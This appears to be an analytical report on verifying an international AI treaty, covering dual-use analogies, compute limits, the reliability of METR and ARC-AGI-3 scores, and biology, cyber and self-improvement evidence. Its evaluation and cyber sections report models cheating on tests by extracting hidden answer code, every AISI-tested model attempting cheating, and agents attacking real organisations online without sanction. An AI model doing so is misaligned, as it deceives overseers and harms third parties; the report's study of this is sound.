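Other treaties already regulate dual-use goods. Andersson Sundén and colleagues contrasted AI chips with sarin, which has no civilian use, but phosgene is a closer comparison. Armies used it as a poison gas in the First World War, and chemical companies now use it to make plastics. The Chemical Weapons Convention treats a toxic chemical as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and the type and quantity are consistent with that purpose.

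According to Wasil and colleagues, 193 states belong to the organisation that enforces the Convention. A member can request an inspection of another at 12 hours' notice, and the accused state cannot refuse. So a treaty can take purpose into account and still attract nearly every country.

With phosgene, though, inspectors can check the owner's explanation against a quantity. A plastics factory uses up phosgene as it makes its product, so they can compare the amount of phosgene it consumed with the amount of plastic it made. If many tonnes are missing, the owner has to explain where they went.

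A model doesn't get used up, and copying it takes almost no resources. One copy is enough for either defence or attack, so no number of copies is suspiciously large. Inspectors could measure the compute used to run the model, but searching a program for flaws takes about the same amount whether the owner means to repair them or exploit them.

Inspectors have also had to tell a banned weapon from a permitted one that looked the same. Under a 1987 treaty, the Soviet Union had to give up its SS-20 missile but could keep the SS-25. Andersson Sundén and colleagues describe how thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory for thirteen years and watched every truck that left, to make sure none carried an SS-20.

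Fujimoto and Benz report that the two missiles were identical on the outside, but experts could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. By contrast, an AI model for defence and one for attack may have no difference to detect.

International nuclear inspectors can do their job without deciding whether a government secretly wants a bomb. As Baker explains, states without nuclear weapons declare all their uranium and plutonium, and the inspectors check that none has gone missing. At first, inspectors concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly missed secret ones. Baker and colleagues based their AI framework partly on this system, with computing time in place of nuclear material.

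### Rules that ignore purpose

States could leave purpose out of an AI treaty. Instead of a *purpose-based rule*, which forbids an activity when someone does it for a particular end, they could adopt an *act-based rule*, which forbids a measurable act whatever the reason for it, as the test ban does with nuclear explosions. Rahman and Tajdari cite a 2025 proposal to restrict or prohibit training above certain amounts of compute while allowing inference. Inspectors would only have to establish how large a run was and whether it was training.

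This is a strong reply to the problem of dual use. The laboratory in the example would have broken the rule if its run exceeded the limit, and nobody would need to decide whether it meant to protect hospitals.

A limit on size would stop a large run that trains a model for medical research along with one that trains a cyberweapon, because a run's size doesn't determine whether it is harmful. The test ban also forbids harmless uses, such as nuclear explosions for mining or digging canals, but hardly any industry relied on those, whereas large training runs are central to the business of the leading AI companies.

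The rule would also miss harmful runs below the limit. The laboratory could fine-tune an existing general-purpose model to find flaws, using a small fraction of the compute. Baker and colleagues exclude small-scale work from their scheme because policing it would require more precise methods and could mean monitoring ordinary people's computers. They acknowledge that a powerful model may be dangerous even when people run it on a small scale.

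Moving the limit reduces one kind of error and increases the other. According to the forecast quoted earlier, lowering it from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP would roughly double the number of models caught by the end of 2028. Some of the added models might be dangerous, but many would be harmless. Baker and colleagues warn that even perfect proof that a run stayed below a limit would not show that the limit prevents the harm it was meant to.

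States could exempt medical or scientific models to reduce the limit's drawbacks, but inspectors would then again have to judge what each model is for. Every developer near the limit would have a reason to describe its work as medical.

### Permitted work beside a suspicious signal

An act-based rule can also permit work that looks much like the forbidden act. The test ban allows *subcritical experiments*, in which scientists study weapons materials without releasing any nuclear energy. Sykes (2000), in *False and Misleading Claims About Verification During the Senate Debate*, explains that these experiments use much of the same equipment as nuclear tests and also take place underground. Outsiders who see the preparations may not be able to tell whether a small nuclear explosion will follow.

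On 14 August 1997, Russia carried out what it said was a subcritical experiment at its Arctic test site on Novaya Zemlya, and the United States observed the activity. Two days later a small earthquake occurred under the nearby Kara Sea. According to Sykes, the US government first located it with only two seismic stations, and someone entered the position of a past nuclear test. On 18 August the CIA issued an alert saying that Russia had probably tested a bomb. The State Department then summoned the Russian ambassador to complain.

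Within hours, the test-ban network's data centre had placed the event well offshore. In the following weeks, seismologists in the United States, Norway, France and Britain identified it as an earthquake. But in October an official of the US National Security Council still called its origin ambiguous, and pointed out that the activity on 14 August had resembled preparations for past nuclear tests.

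On 4 November the CIA stated that the event was not nuclear and almost certainly had nothing to do with the test site, but said that experts couldn't be sure whether it was an explosion or an earthquake. Sykes replied that a chemical explosion at sea would have left a distinctive peak in the seismic record, and there was none. He was arguing for the treaty's ratification and wanted the officials responsible replaced or reprimanded, so his account is not impartial, but the CIA itself had dropped the accusation of a nuclear test.

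The permitted experiment made an innocent earthquake look suspicious, and the earthquake's location cleared Russia. AI inspectors often couldn't rely on location, because the permitted work and the suspicious signal would be at the same site. A data centre might be allowed to run inference, fine-tune models and train small ones. Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that their detector would also pick up the permitted training, and could not tell which run a signal came from or how large that run was.

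## Why one model can receive several evaluation scores

Physical measurements can show that a developer trained a model, but not what the model can do, so a treaty that limited dangerous capabilities would depend on evaluations. Rival states could interpret a model's score the same way only if the score were *reliable*, meaning that repeated or independent measurements of the same model gave the same number, whether or not that number predicted real harm.

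To produce a score, testers choose the tasks and the harness, which is the software, tools and instructions the model runs with. They also decide how much effort to put into getting the model's best performance, how many attempts to allow, how to grade the results and often which statistical model to apply. Competent testers make these choices differently, and some of them have changed a leading model's score by a factor of two or more.

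### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's ability in human working time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced its measure, the *50 per cent time horizon*, which is the time humans typically take to do tasks that the model has a 50 per cent chance of completing. A model with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that would take a human expert two hours, though the model usually works several times faster.

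According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks, most of which involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. It averages the times of their successful attempts to get each task's length. Testers then give the model suitable tools, make adjustments using a small practice set, and run the model six times on each task in a larger test set. Human reviewers and software check the runs for cheating.

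The last step is to fit a curve to the passes and failures. METR (2026), in a March post on its modelling assumptions, gives a formula that can be rewritten as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the predicted chance of success, t is the task's length, h is the model's horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half for any β. Software finds the h and β that make the observed results most likely, giving less weight to each task from a large family of similar ones.

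The same curve gives a horizon for any other success rate. For 80 per cent, it is

h × (1/4)^(1/β)

For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, the 50 per cent horizon, h, was 11 hours 59 minutes. METR's figures imply a β of about 0.6, which puts the model's 80 per cent horizon at about 1 hour 10 minutes. A government could quote the shorter figure to play down the model or the longer one to raise an alarm.

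### Choosing and timing the tasks

About 15 per cent of METR's tasks are public, so a developer could have trained a model on them, even by accident. When METR left these tasks out, the time horizons of most models changed by 5 to 10 per cent, but that of Opus 4.6 fell by 40 per cent, to 7 hours 11 minutes. A handful of AI-research tasks caused almost all of the drop. Opus 4.6 passed one of these tasks on every attempt, while the previous version of the model had failed it every time.

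Anthropic told METR that it had not trained Opus 4.6 on the public tasks, and METR found no sign in its own simple checks that the model had memorised the ones that raised its score. METR thinks the model is probably good at that kind of work. If so, leaving those tasks out discards real evidence of ability. But METR also considers a score based only on private tasks reasonable, and a government that distrusted Anthropic would surely prefer that score.

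The task lengths are uncertain too. In January 2026, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest. From tasks with both an estimate and a measured time, METR later worked out that 80 per cent of estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. The tasks listed as longest are probably shorter than listed, because extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. Correcting for this would lower the horizon of Opus 4.6 to about 7 hours 38 minutes, but METR could not rule out any correction from zero to 60 per cent.

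Another reasonable correction raises the models' time horizons. METR's average task times leave out people who tried a task and failed, which makes hard tasks look quicker than they are. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) accounts for the failed attempts and finds horizons 28 to 47 per cent longer.

In November 2026, METR added tasks that take people far longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an MIT Technology Review report. One task was to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the models' designs useful. Models that do well on coding can therefore look much weaker when a tester includes more work that calls for judgment. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's own account of the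 update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

### One model in two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of puzzle games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. In September 2026, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize published two scores for the model on the same day, 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent.

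ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the scores came from two harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses *compaction*, which condenses a long conversation to make room for more.

ARC Prize also varied Astra's *reasoning effort*, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts. Choosing this setting is part of *elicitation*, which is how testers try to bring out a model's best performance.

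| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The effort setting changed the score greatly in the Standard harness and hardly at all in the other harness. A tester who used the Standard harness at low effort would have reported 17.5 per cent, less than Astra scored with no reasoning. The two published scores also come from different effort settings. Switching harnesses changes the score by 36 percentage points at maximum effort and by 45 at high effort.

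ARC Prize defends the Standard harness as a fair basis for comparison because it gives every company's models the same minimal interface. It also believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under these conditions.

OpenAI had argued for a different harness in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Its engineers found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. When they retained the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI uses both features in its products and recommends that testers use them too.

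OpenAI gains from higher scores, but its argument is sound if the goal is to measure what users can do with the model. ARC Prize's harness is better for ranking companies on equal terms. A monitoring body would probably care more about what users can do, since a state with a powerful model would be unlikely to run it without its usual memory. ARC Prize now publishes both results and labels each with the harness used.

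However, the harness label can be dropped when a score is reported. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the model's score as 99.9 per cent. Many news reports compared this with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, which came from a different harness, Standard, as TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out. TNW admits that it had made the same comparison. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 per cent to Sol's 7.8, a lead that is still very large but much smaller than the reports implied.

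### Attempts and marks

The number of attempts matters because a model may pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always passed about a third, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Suppose it passes each mixed task half the time, for an overall success rate of 50 per cent. The rate rises to about 66 per cent if testers allow six attempts per task and count any success as a pass, and falls to about 34 per cent if they require all six to succeed.

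Neither the most generous nor the strictest of these rules is more objective than the other. The most generous suits a test of hacking, because an attacker who can try repeatedly needs to succeed only once, while the strictest suits a system that has to work every time.

Testers also have to decide whether to fail an unfinished task or give partial credit. A model that completes nine of the ten steps in every task would score zero under a pass-or-fail rule and 90 per cent if each step earned a mark. Partial credit measures how close a model comes to succeeding, while a pass-or-fail score measures how often it completes the whole task. METR marks its tasks pass or fail, mostly with automatic checks. When it judged the work as a whole instead, the models did substantially worse.

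A score can reflect efficiency as well as success. ARC Prize reports that humans can solve all of the ARC-AGI-3 environments, yet OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48 per cent. Both can be true because some testers did not solve every environment, and the score also depends on how many actions a player takes compared with a human baseline.

Faulty questions can distort a score under any of these rules. If the answer key is wrong for 10 of 50 questions, a perfect mathematician will score 80 per cent on every attempt. METR often has to restart its test runs, sometimes because the tasks need fixing. Scores from before and after such a fix are not strictly comparable, even for the same model.

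### Three ways to count cheating

A model can also raise its score by finding and exploiting a fault in the test. METR (2026) reported in June that GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same type of harness. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it submitted unfinished work containing code designed to reveal the hidden tests.

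METR calculated Sol's time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

All three figures come from the same test runs, yet the largest is about 24 times the smallest. The interval for the middle figure extends past five years of full-time work because discarding the cheating runs left METR with no data on several informative long tasks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the lowest figure puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6.

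Each treatment is defensible. A model that cheats has not done the task as set, which is a reason to fail it. But the run doesn't show that the model would have failed if it had followed the rules, so a tester could reasonably discard the run. An inspector worried about cyberattacks might count some of the cheating as success, since finding a hole in a test environment takes some of the same skill as breaking into a computer. But that would be success at a different task from the one METR set, and would be little evidence of how long a piece of honest work Sol could complete.

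METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models at software and research tasks, based on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but a rival government might not trust that statement or the scores OpenAI shared.

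METR believes the amount of cheating depends partly on the harness's instructions and the exact wording of the tasks, so another team might have seen less. Models also sometimes recognise that they are being tested, which may change how they behave.

### Fitting the curve

Analysts who agree on every pass and failure can still calculate different horizons. On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting software, which had included a penalty for steep slopes that made every curve a little too shallow. For a strong model, a shallower curve reaches 50 per cent at a longer task length. With the same test results, removing the penalty lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent.

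Even leading models occasionally fail very easy tasks, and the software flattens the whole curve to fit those failures. As a test, METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were better than the real ones.

METR also tried other shapes of curve, and the reasonable ones gave horizons for Opus 4.6 that differed by a factor of about 1.5. The version that best predicted held-out results used the same slope for every model. The published figures imply a horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes for Opus 4.6 under this version. Combining changes can lower the estimate further.

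| Analysis of the Opus 4.6 results | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 11 h 59 min |
| Same slope for every model | about 8 h 20 min |
| Correction for errors in task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Public tasks left out | 7 h 11 min |
| Public tasks left out and task lengths corrected | 5 h 20 min |

METR points out that reasonable alternative analyses generally give results within its confidence intervals, which often extend by a factor of two in each direction. This is reassuring about METR's honesty but less reassuring for a treaty, because if a rule applied to models with a time horizon above eight hours, competent analysts could disagree about whether it covered Opus 4.6.

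Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questions METR's time-horizon scale. METR's formula assumes that every tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans adds the same amount of difficulty for a model. Fithian dropped this assumption and re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Difficulty hardly rose between task lengths of about 2 and 30 minutes, so a model can go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

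The trend over time is less sensitive to such choices than the individual horizons are. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. For example, an error in the human times that affects all tasks alike could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but it would move old and new models together. Analysts might therefore agree on how fast AI is improving while disagreeing about how capable a given model is. In January 2026, one of the original paper's main authors complained in a post for METR (2026) that many people overstate how precise the measurements are.

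### Error that more runs cannot remove

Part of the uncertainty in any score is random. A model that passes a task half the time may pass two runs out of six, or five. The standard error of its success rate on that task is about 20 percentage points with six runs and about 2 with 600.

Repeating the same tasks doesn't show how the model would do on others, so testers also need more tasks. In January 2026, METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and more than doubled the number that take eight hours or longer. The upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

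Repeating an evaluation does not resolve a difference in scores caused by the procedure. If one team tested Astra a thousand times in the Standard harness at maximum effort, its average would settle near 62.7 per cent. The average for a team using the Provider Adapter harness would settle near 98.6 per cent. The extra runs would make each team more certain of its own average, but would not bring the two averages closer together.

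METR's confidence intervals account for chance in the selection of tasks and in the runs, but not for the choice of procedure. That is why the interval of 5 to 40 hours around Sol's lowest figure does not include 71 or 270 hours.

### A fixed public protocol

States could remove much of this spread by agreeing on a procedure in advance and publishing it, as the test ban's Data Centre does with its screening criteria. The procedure would specify the tasks, the harness, the effort setting, the number of runs, how to treat cheating, and the curve. Laboratories in rival countries that followed it should then get nearly the same score. Much of this is practical, since METR already publishes its analysis code and data, and ARC Prize publishes its testing software.

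Some steps would still require judgment. Before a test, METR chooses a harness to suit the model and fixes failures it considers spurious. Afterwards, human reviewers decide which suspicious runs involved cheating. Rival reviewers would have to agree on those decisions run by run, and the score of a model like Sol depends heavily on them.

Publishing the tasks would also let developers train their models on them. METR keeps most of its tasks private and asks developers not to train on the rest. If a monitoring body did the same, the states would have to trust whoever held the private tasks. They could all check the test if the body published every task, but a high score might then mean only that a developer had prepared for it.

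A protocol would also need frequent revision. In March 2026, METR's suite had no task longer than 30 hours. By May, METR had warned that the suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and in November it added longer tasks. The states would have to negotiate each revision knowing roughly how their own models would do under it. The parties to the test ban have not had this problem, because nuclear explosions do not become too large for seismometers to measure.

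Even a protocol that everyone accepted could be wrong. In the late 1970s, American analysts all used the same bias correction for Soviet tests, and all overestimated the yields. They could eventually check their method against explosions of known yield, but no developer can supply a model whose true capability is known. If every state adopted the Standard harness, they would all agree that Astra scores 62.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, even though anyone using OpenAI's own memory features could get nearly perfect results from the same model.

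## From a test score to a claim about the world

Rival governments that agreed on a model's score could still disagree about what it showed. *Validity* is the degree to which a score supports the conclusion someone draws from it, so it depends on the conclusion as well as the score. A high score on written questions about viruses is good evidence that a model knows virology, but much weaker evidence that it could help an untrained person produce a virus.

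Psychologists faced this problem long before AI testers. They wanted to measure qualities such as anxiety, which nobody can observe directly, so they had no true value to compare a score with. In 1955 Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed checking scores against a network of predictions instead. If a test measures anxiety, people with high scores should behave as a theory of anxiety predicts, and if they don't, either the test or the theory is wrong. They called the unobservable quality a construct, and a test that measures it has *construct validity*.

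Capability is also a construct. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences, notes that a high score on a benchmark with low construct validity may be irrelevant or even misleading. One way to check whether it is misleading is to compare scores with what happens outside the test. Researchers have begun to do this in biology, computer security and AI research, but analysts who accept the same results still draw opposite conclusions from them.

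### Novices in a biology laboratory

By 2025 the leading models outperformed experts on written tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether such models would also help beginners do laboratory work. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, who worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They gave 77 participants, chosen at random, access to models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet. The other 76 had only the internet. The staff who judged the results did not know who was in which group.

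The tasks resembled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The preregistered main measure was the share of people who completed all three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) and five in the internet group (6.6 per cent) completed all three.

An analyst could fairly report that the trial showed no significant help from AI. The participants' opinions support that reading. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, and the AI group grew less confident over the weeks that the models were helping.

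Another analyst could fairly report that the trial did not rule out substantial help. Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead of the group without AI. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 per cent without AI and 40.4 per cent with it, but the actual rates were so low that the trial could easily miss an effect. It had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6 per cent to about 12 per cent.

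The researchers also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent range of 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group got further at 21 of the 22 steps they tracked. They chose the pooled analysis after the trial, which makes it weaker evidence than the registered measure, though other versions of the model gave broadly similar results.

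The two analysts could agree on a neutral reading, that the trial did not show that AI helps and did not rule out an effect of up to about 2.6 times on a typical task. They would still disagree about what to assume in the meantime. Hong and colleagues' significance test started by assuming that AI makes no difference, whereas the test ban's screening rule starts by assuming an explosion. A monitoring body that applied the test ban's caution here might assume that AI doubles a novice's chances until a trial shows otherwise. This trial would not rule out that assumption, since 2 is well inside the range.

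The age of the models limits both readings. Participants started with Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, and had GPT-5 only for the last two weeks. These models often gave wrong answers in the DNA task, and Hong and colleagues note that newer specialised systems make far fewer such errors. They caution against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

The trial had other limits. It was easier than a real attempt because the participants had a fully equipped laboratory, did not have to obtain materials, and did the tasks separately instead of carrying one project through to the end. It also provides little evidence about trained scientists, who are better at spotting a model's mistakes, so a government worried about another state's weapons laboratory would learn very little from it.

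### From a simulated network to a real one

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models' ability to attack computer networks. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI uses 95 narrow tasks, each testing a particular skill, and *cyber ranges*, simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a whole attack. On the expert-level narrow tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had an average pass rate of 71.4 per cent and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview 68.6 per cent.

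One cyber range simulates a company's network and takes 32 steps to complete. GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete it, succeeding in 2 of 10 attempts. Tech Jack Solutions' *UK AISI Appraisal Finds Frontier AI Exceeds Autonomous Cybersecurity Benchmarks* gives 6 of 10 for Mythos in May 2026, but it labels the figure as reported and is not a strong source. With only ten attempts, a model that succeeds twice could have a true success rate anywhere from about 3 to 56 per cent.

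Completion rates on a long task can exaggerate a small improvement. Suppose a model has the same chance of success at each of a task's 32 steps and cannot retry. To finish one attempt in five, it needs a success rate of about 95.1 per cent per step. At 98.4 per cent per step, it finishes three attempts in five. An analyst could describe this change as a tripling of the model's ability to attack a network or as a gain of about 3 percentage points in its reliability per step.

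Cheating can make a completion rate misleading, as it did with METR's time horizons. In its July 2026 report *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, AISI reported that every model it had tested for cheating had attempted it.

An AI that honestly completes a simulated attack may still fail against a real company. Security staff might notice the intruder halfway through and cut off access, and an attacker who sets off an alarm may not get a second attempt, let alone a tenth. A simulation without such defenders measures the success rate against a passive network. Analysts who accept that rate could still disagree widely about how much a good defence would lower it.

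Evidence from live systems emerged in 2026. Ghaffary mentions in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some training after finding that its models had hacked the start-up Hugging Face. It is no longer plausible that such models can break only into simulations. But a successful break-in doesn't show how often the models succeed, or how they would do against a bank or a power company with stronger defences.

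Another incident occurred during AISI's own testing on 28 July, when it ran a cyber exercise 122 times with seven models. According to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs. Most of these runs involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, and the rest OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

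The incident is mainly evidence of *propensity*, what a model tends to do, rather than capability. A model may be able to attack a real organisation but never try, or it may try often and fail. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, found the behaviour "entirely unsurprising" because AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and disabled the developers' filters. This explains how the agents reached real targets, but not why they acted against them without permission. AISI itself urged caution in interpreting the incident. The rate of 10 runs in 122 is also specific to that exercise and mix of models.

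### The model or the product

The filters that AISI disabled are called *classifiers*, separate programs that check requests and answers and block dangerous ones. AISI says it turns them off to measure what the models can actually do.

In September 2026 it reported on GPT-6 Astra, which it had also tested without OpenAI's cyber classifiers. In simulations, Astra was more likely than OpenAI's earlier models to carry out unsanctioned attacks on software that other organisations depend on. TNW reported that Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

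OpenAI could accept both figures and still object that customers cannot buy the system AISI tested, because the product they get combines the model with classifiers and other safeguards. A rival government could reply that OpenAI's own staff have the model without those safeguards, and that an intelligence service might obtain a copy.

Both are right, because they concern different users. Testers should measure the product to assess misuse by the public, and the model alone to assess misuse by a state that controls a developer or steals its model. A treaty between states would mostly concern misuse by states, which favours AISI's approach. Hong and colleagues also used models without safety classifiers in the biology trial, which suited their aim of measuring the help the models could give.

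A test of the product also goes out of date when someone finds a way past its safeguards. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique for defeating some of the best-defended systems. A good product score is therefore evidence about the safeguards on the day of the test, and a monitoring body that relied on it would have to keep repeating the test.

### AI that helps to build AI

AI companies now use their models to write code and run experiments for the next generation of models. If each model speeds up work on its successor, progress could accelerate, which is called *recursive self-improvement*. Analysts disagree about how much of the work AI does now (the level), how fast capabilities are improving (the rate), and whether the improvement will lead to further improvement (the meaning). They often use evidence about one of these questions to argue about another.

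The best-known figure for the level comes from Anthropic. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used a scale developed by Epoch AI, on which "leads" means the AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area Anthropic measured.

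Anthropic compiled the figure from internal records, including Slack messages, and used its own models to rate the work. Outsiders cannot repeat the rating, and a change in how staff record their work could affect the result. Still, a rise from under 1 per cent to 26 per cent is too large to dismiss as a change in record-keeping without evidence that record-keeping changed.

The figure does not measure how much faster the research goes. If Claude finished its 26 per cent of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would be 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. It could be faster still if Claude also sped up the work that people lead. Progress could also accelerate substantially before research is fully automated. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, an assessment of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, criticised Anthropic's argument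 for missing this possibility.

METR then examined the rate directly, reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff from August to October 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's finding that benchmark scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Anthropic had already published lower estimates in its system cards, the reports developers issue with new models, while its employees gave a much higher figure for their own work.

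| Evidence about Anthropic | Estimated speed-up |
|---|---|
| System card for Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 times |
| System card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times |
| METR, from benchmark scores | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, overall judgment | About 2 times (1.3 to 3) |
| Employees, on their own productivity | About 12 times |

The employees' figure need not contradict the others, because one person can write code much faster while the company still waits for experiments to finish. METR treated these informal polls as very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

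Whether analysts see an acceleration has depended partly on which models they could examine. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argued in September that there was no sign of one yet. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that with public models alone one can argue that the rate has not changed, apart from a single jump at Mythos. METR's data included unreleased Anthropic models, which made the acceleration much clearer. METR's conclusion is better supported on this point, but Naam could not have reached it from the data available to him.

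METR used Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an earlier analysis of Mythos Preview, suggested that Anthropic might optimise its models more for its internal benchmarks, which would inflate their scores. METR acknowledges that the index covers tasks whose results are easy to check, so it may overstate progress on other work. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later rate look faster by comparison.

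Even when people agree that AI progress has accelerated, there can be several possible causes. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd listed some for the jump in spring 2026. Anthropic might have been catching up with its rivals, used an unusually large amount of training compute, or taught its models general skills that improved many scores at once. AI might also have made its researchers more productive. METR later ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration it measured. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of it, but called this estimate very uncertain.

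### Whether the acceleration can sustain itself

An acceleration is *self-sustaining* if AI alone is enough to keep speeding up progress, without more researchers, chips or other outside inputs. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, express the condition as a product of *elasticities*. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1 per cent change in another. Their condition is

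r × s × c > 1

Here r is how much more efficient training algorithms become when research effort grows by 1 per cent, s is how much effective research effort grows when AI capabilities improve, and c is how much capabilities improve when algorithms become more efficient. If the product is above 1, an improvement in algorithms leads to a proportionally larger improvement in the next round. If it is below 1, the effect fades unless someone adds more people or compute.

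Applying this to Epoch AI's index, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a one-point gain in capability would have to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They estimate from reports of how much AI helps engineers that the real gain has been about 9 per cent since coding agents became available, so the feedback would have to be about 1.7 times as strong as it has been. They call this a rough calculation and add that the gain has recently been increasing.

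Naam's *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* also concludes that the feedback is too weak, but estimates that it would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong. The two estimates of the shortfall differ by a factor of three to six. At the rate of improvement METR reports, a government would have much less time to prepare if Cunningham and colleagues were right.

METR's finding of a doubled rate does not settle whether progress meets the condition for self-sustaining acceleration. That condition holds inputs such as compute fixed, and Anthropic's compute kept growing during the period, though its growth did not accelerate. Cunningham works at METR, and his September paper is compatible with METR's November report. Mowshowitz nonetheless reads the report as a sign that full recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away if one naively extends the trend. But METR said it had no confidence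 in its conclusion that no major obstacle would stop progress over the next 12 months.

The acceleration might also be narrow. Cunningham and colleagues describe a case in which AI rapidly gets better at improving algorithms but improves more slowly at most other work. A rising index would then be valid evidence about AI research but poor evidence about, say, biology. Two states could agree that a company's models were improving twice as fast and still disagree about whether the danger was growing at the same pace.

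### What would narrow each dispute

For biology, researchers could run a larger trial with current models. By a standard calculation, it would need more than 400 people in each group to have a 90 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds from 6.6 per cent. States would also have to agree beforehand on how large an effect matters and on what to assume if the result is inconclusive. Developers will always have replaced the tested models by the time a months-long trial ends, so the trial would serve best as a check on faster tests. If those tests predicted its outcome, analysts would have reason to trust them for the next model.

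For computer security, AISI or a similar body could add active defenders to its cyber ranges and run many more attempts. It could also test each model with and without its safeguards and publish both results, which would show what the model can do and how much the safeguards prevent. Reports of real attacks would be more informative if companies also disclosed failed attempts, because a success rate can't be calculated without them.

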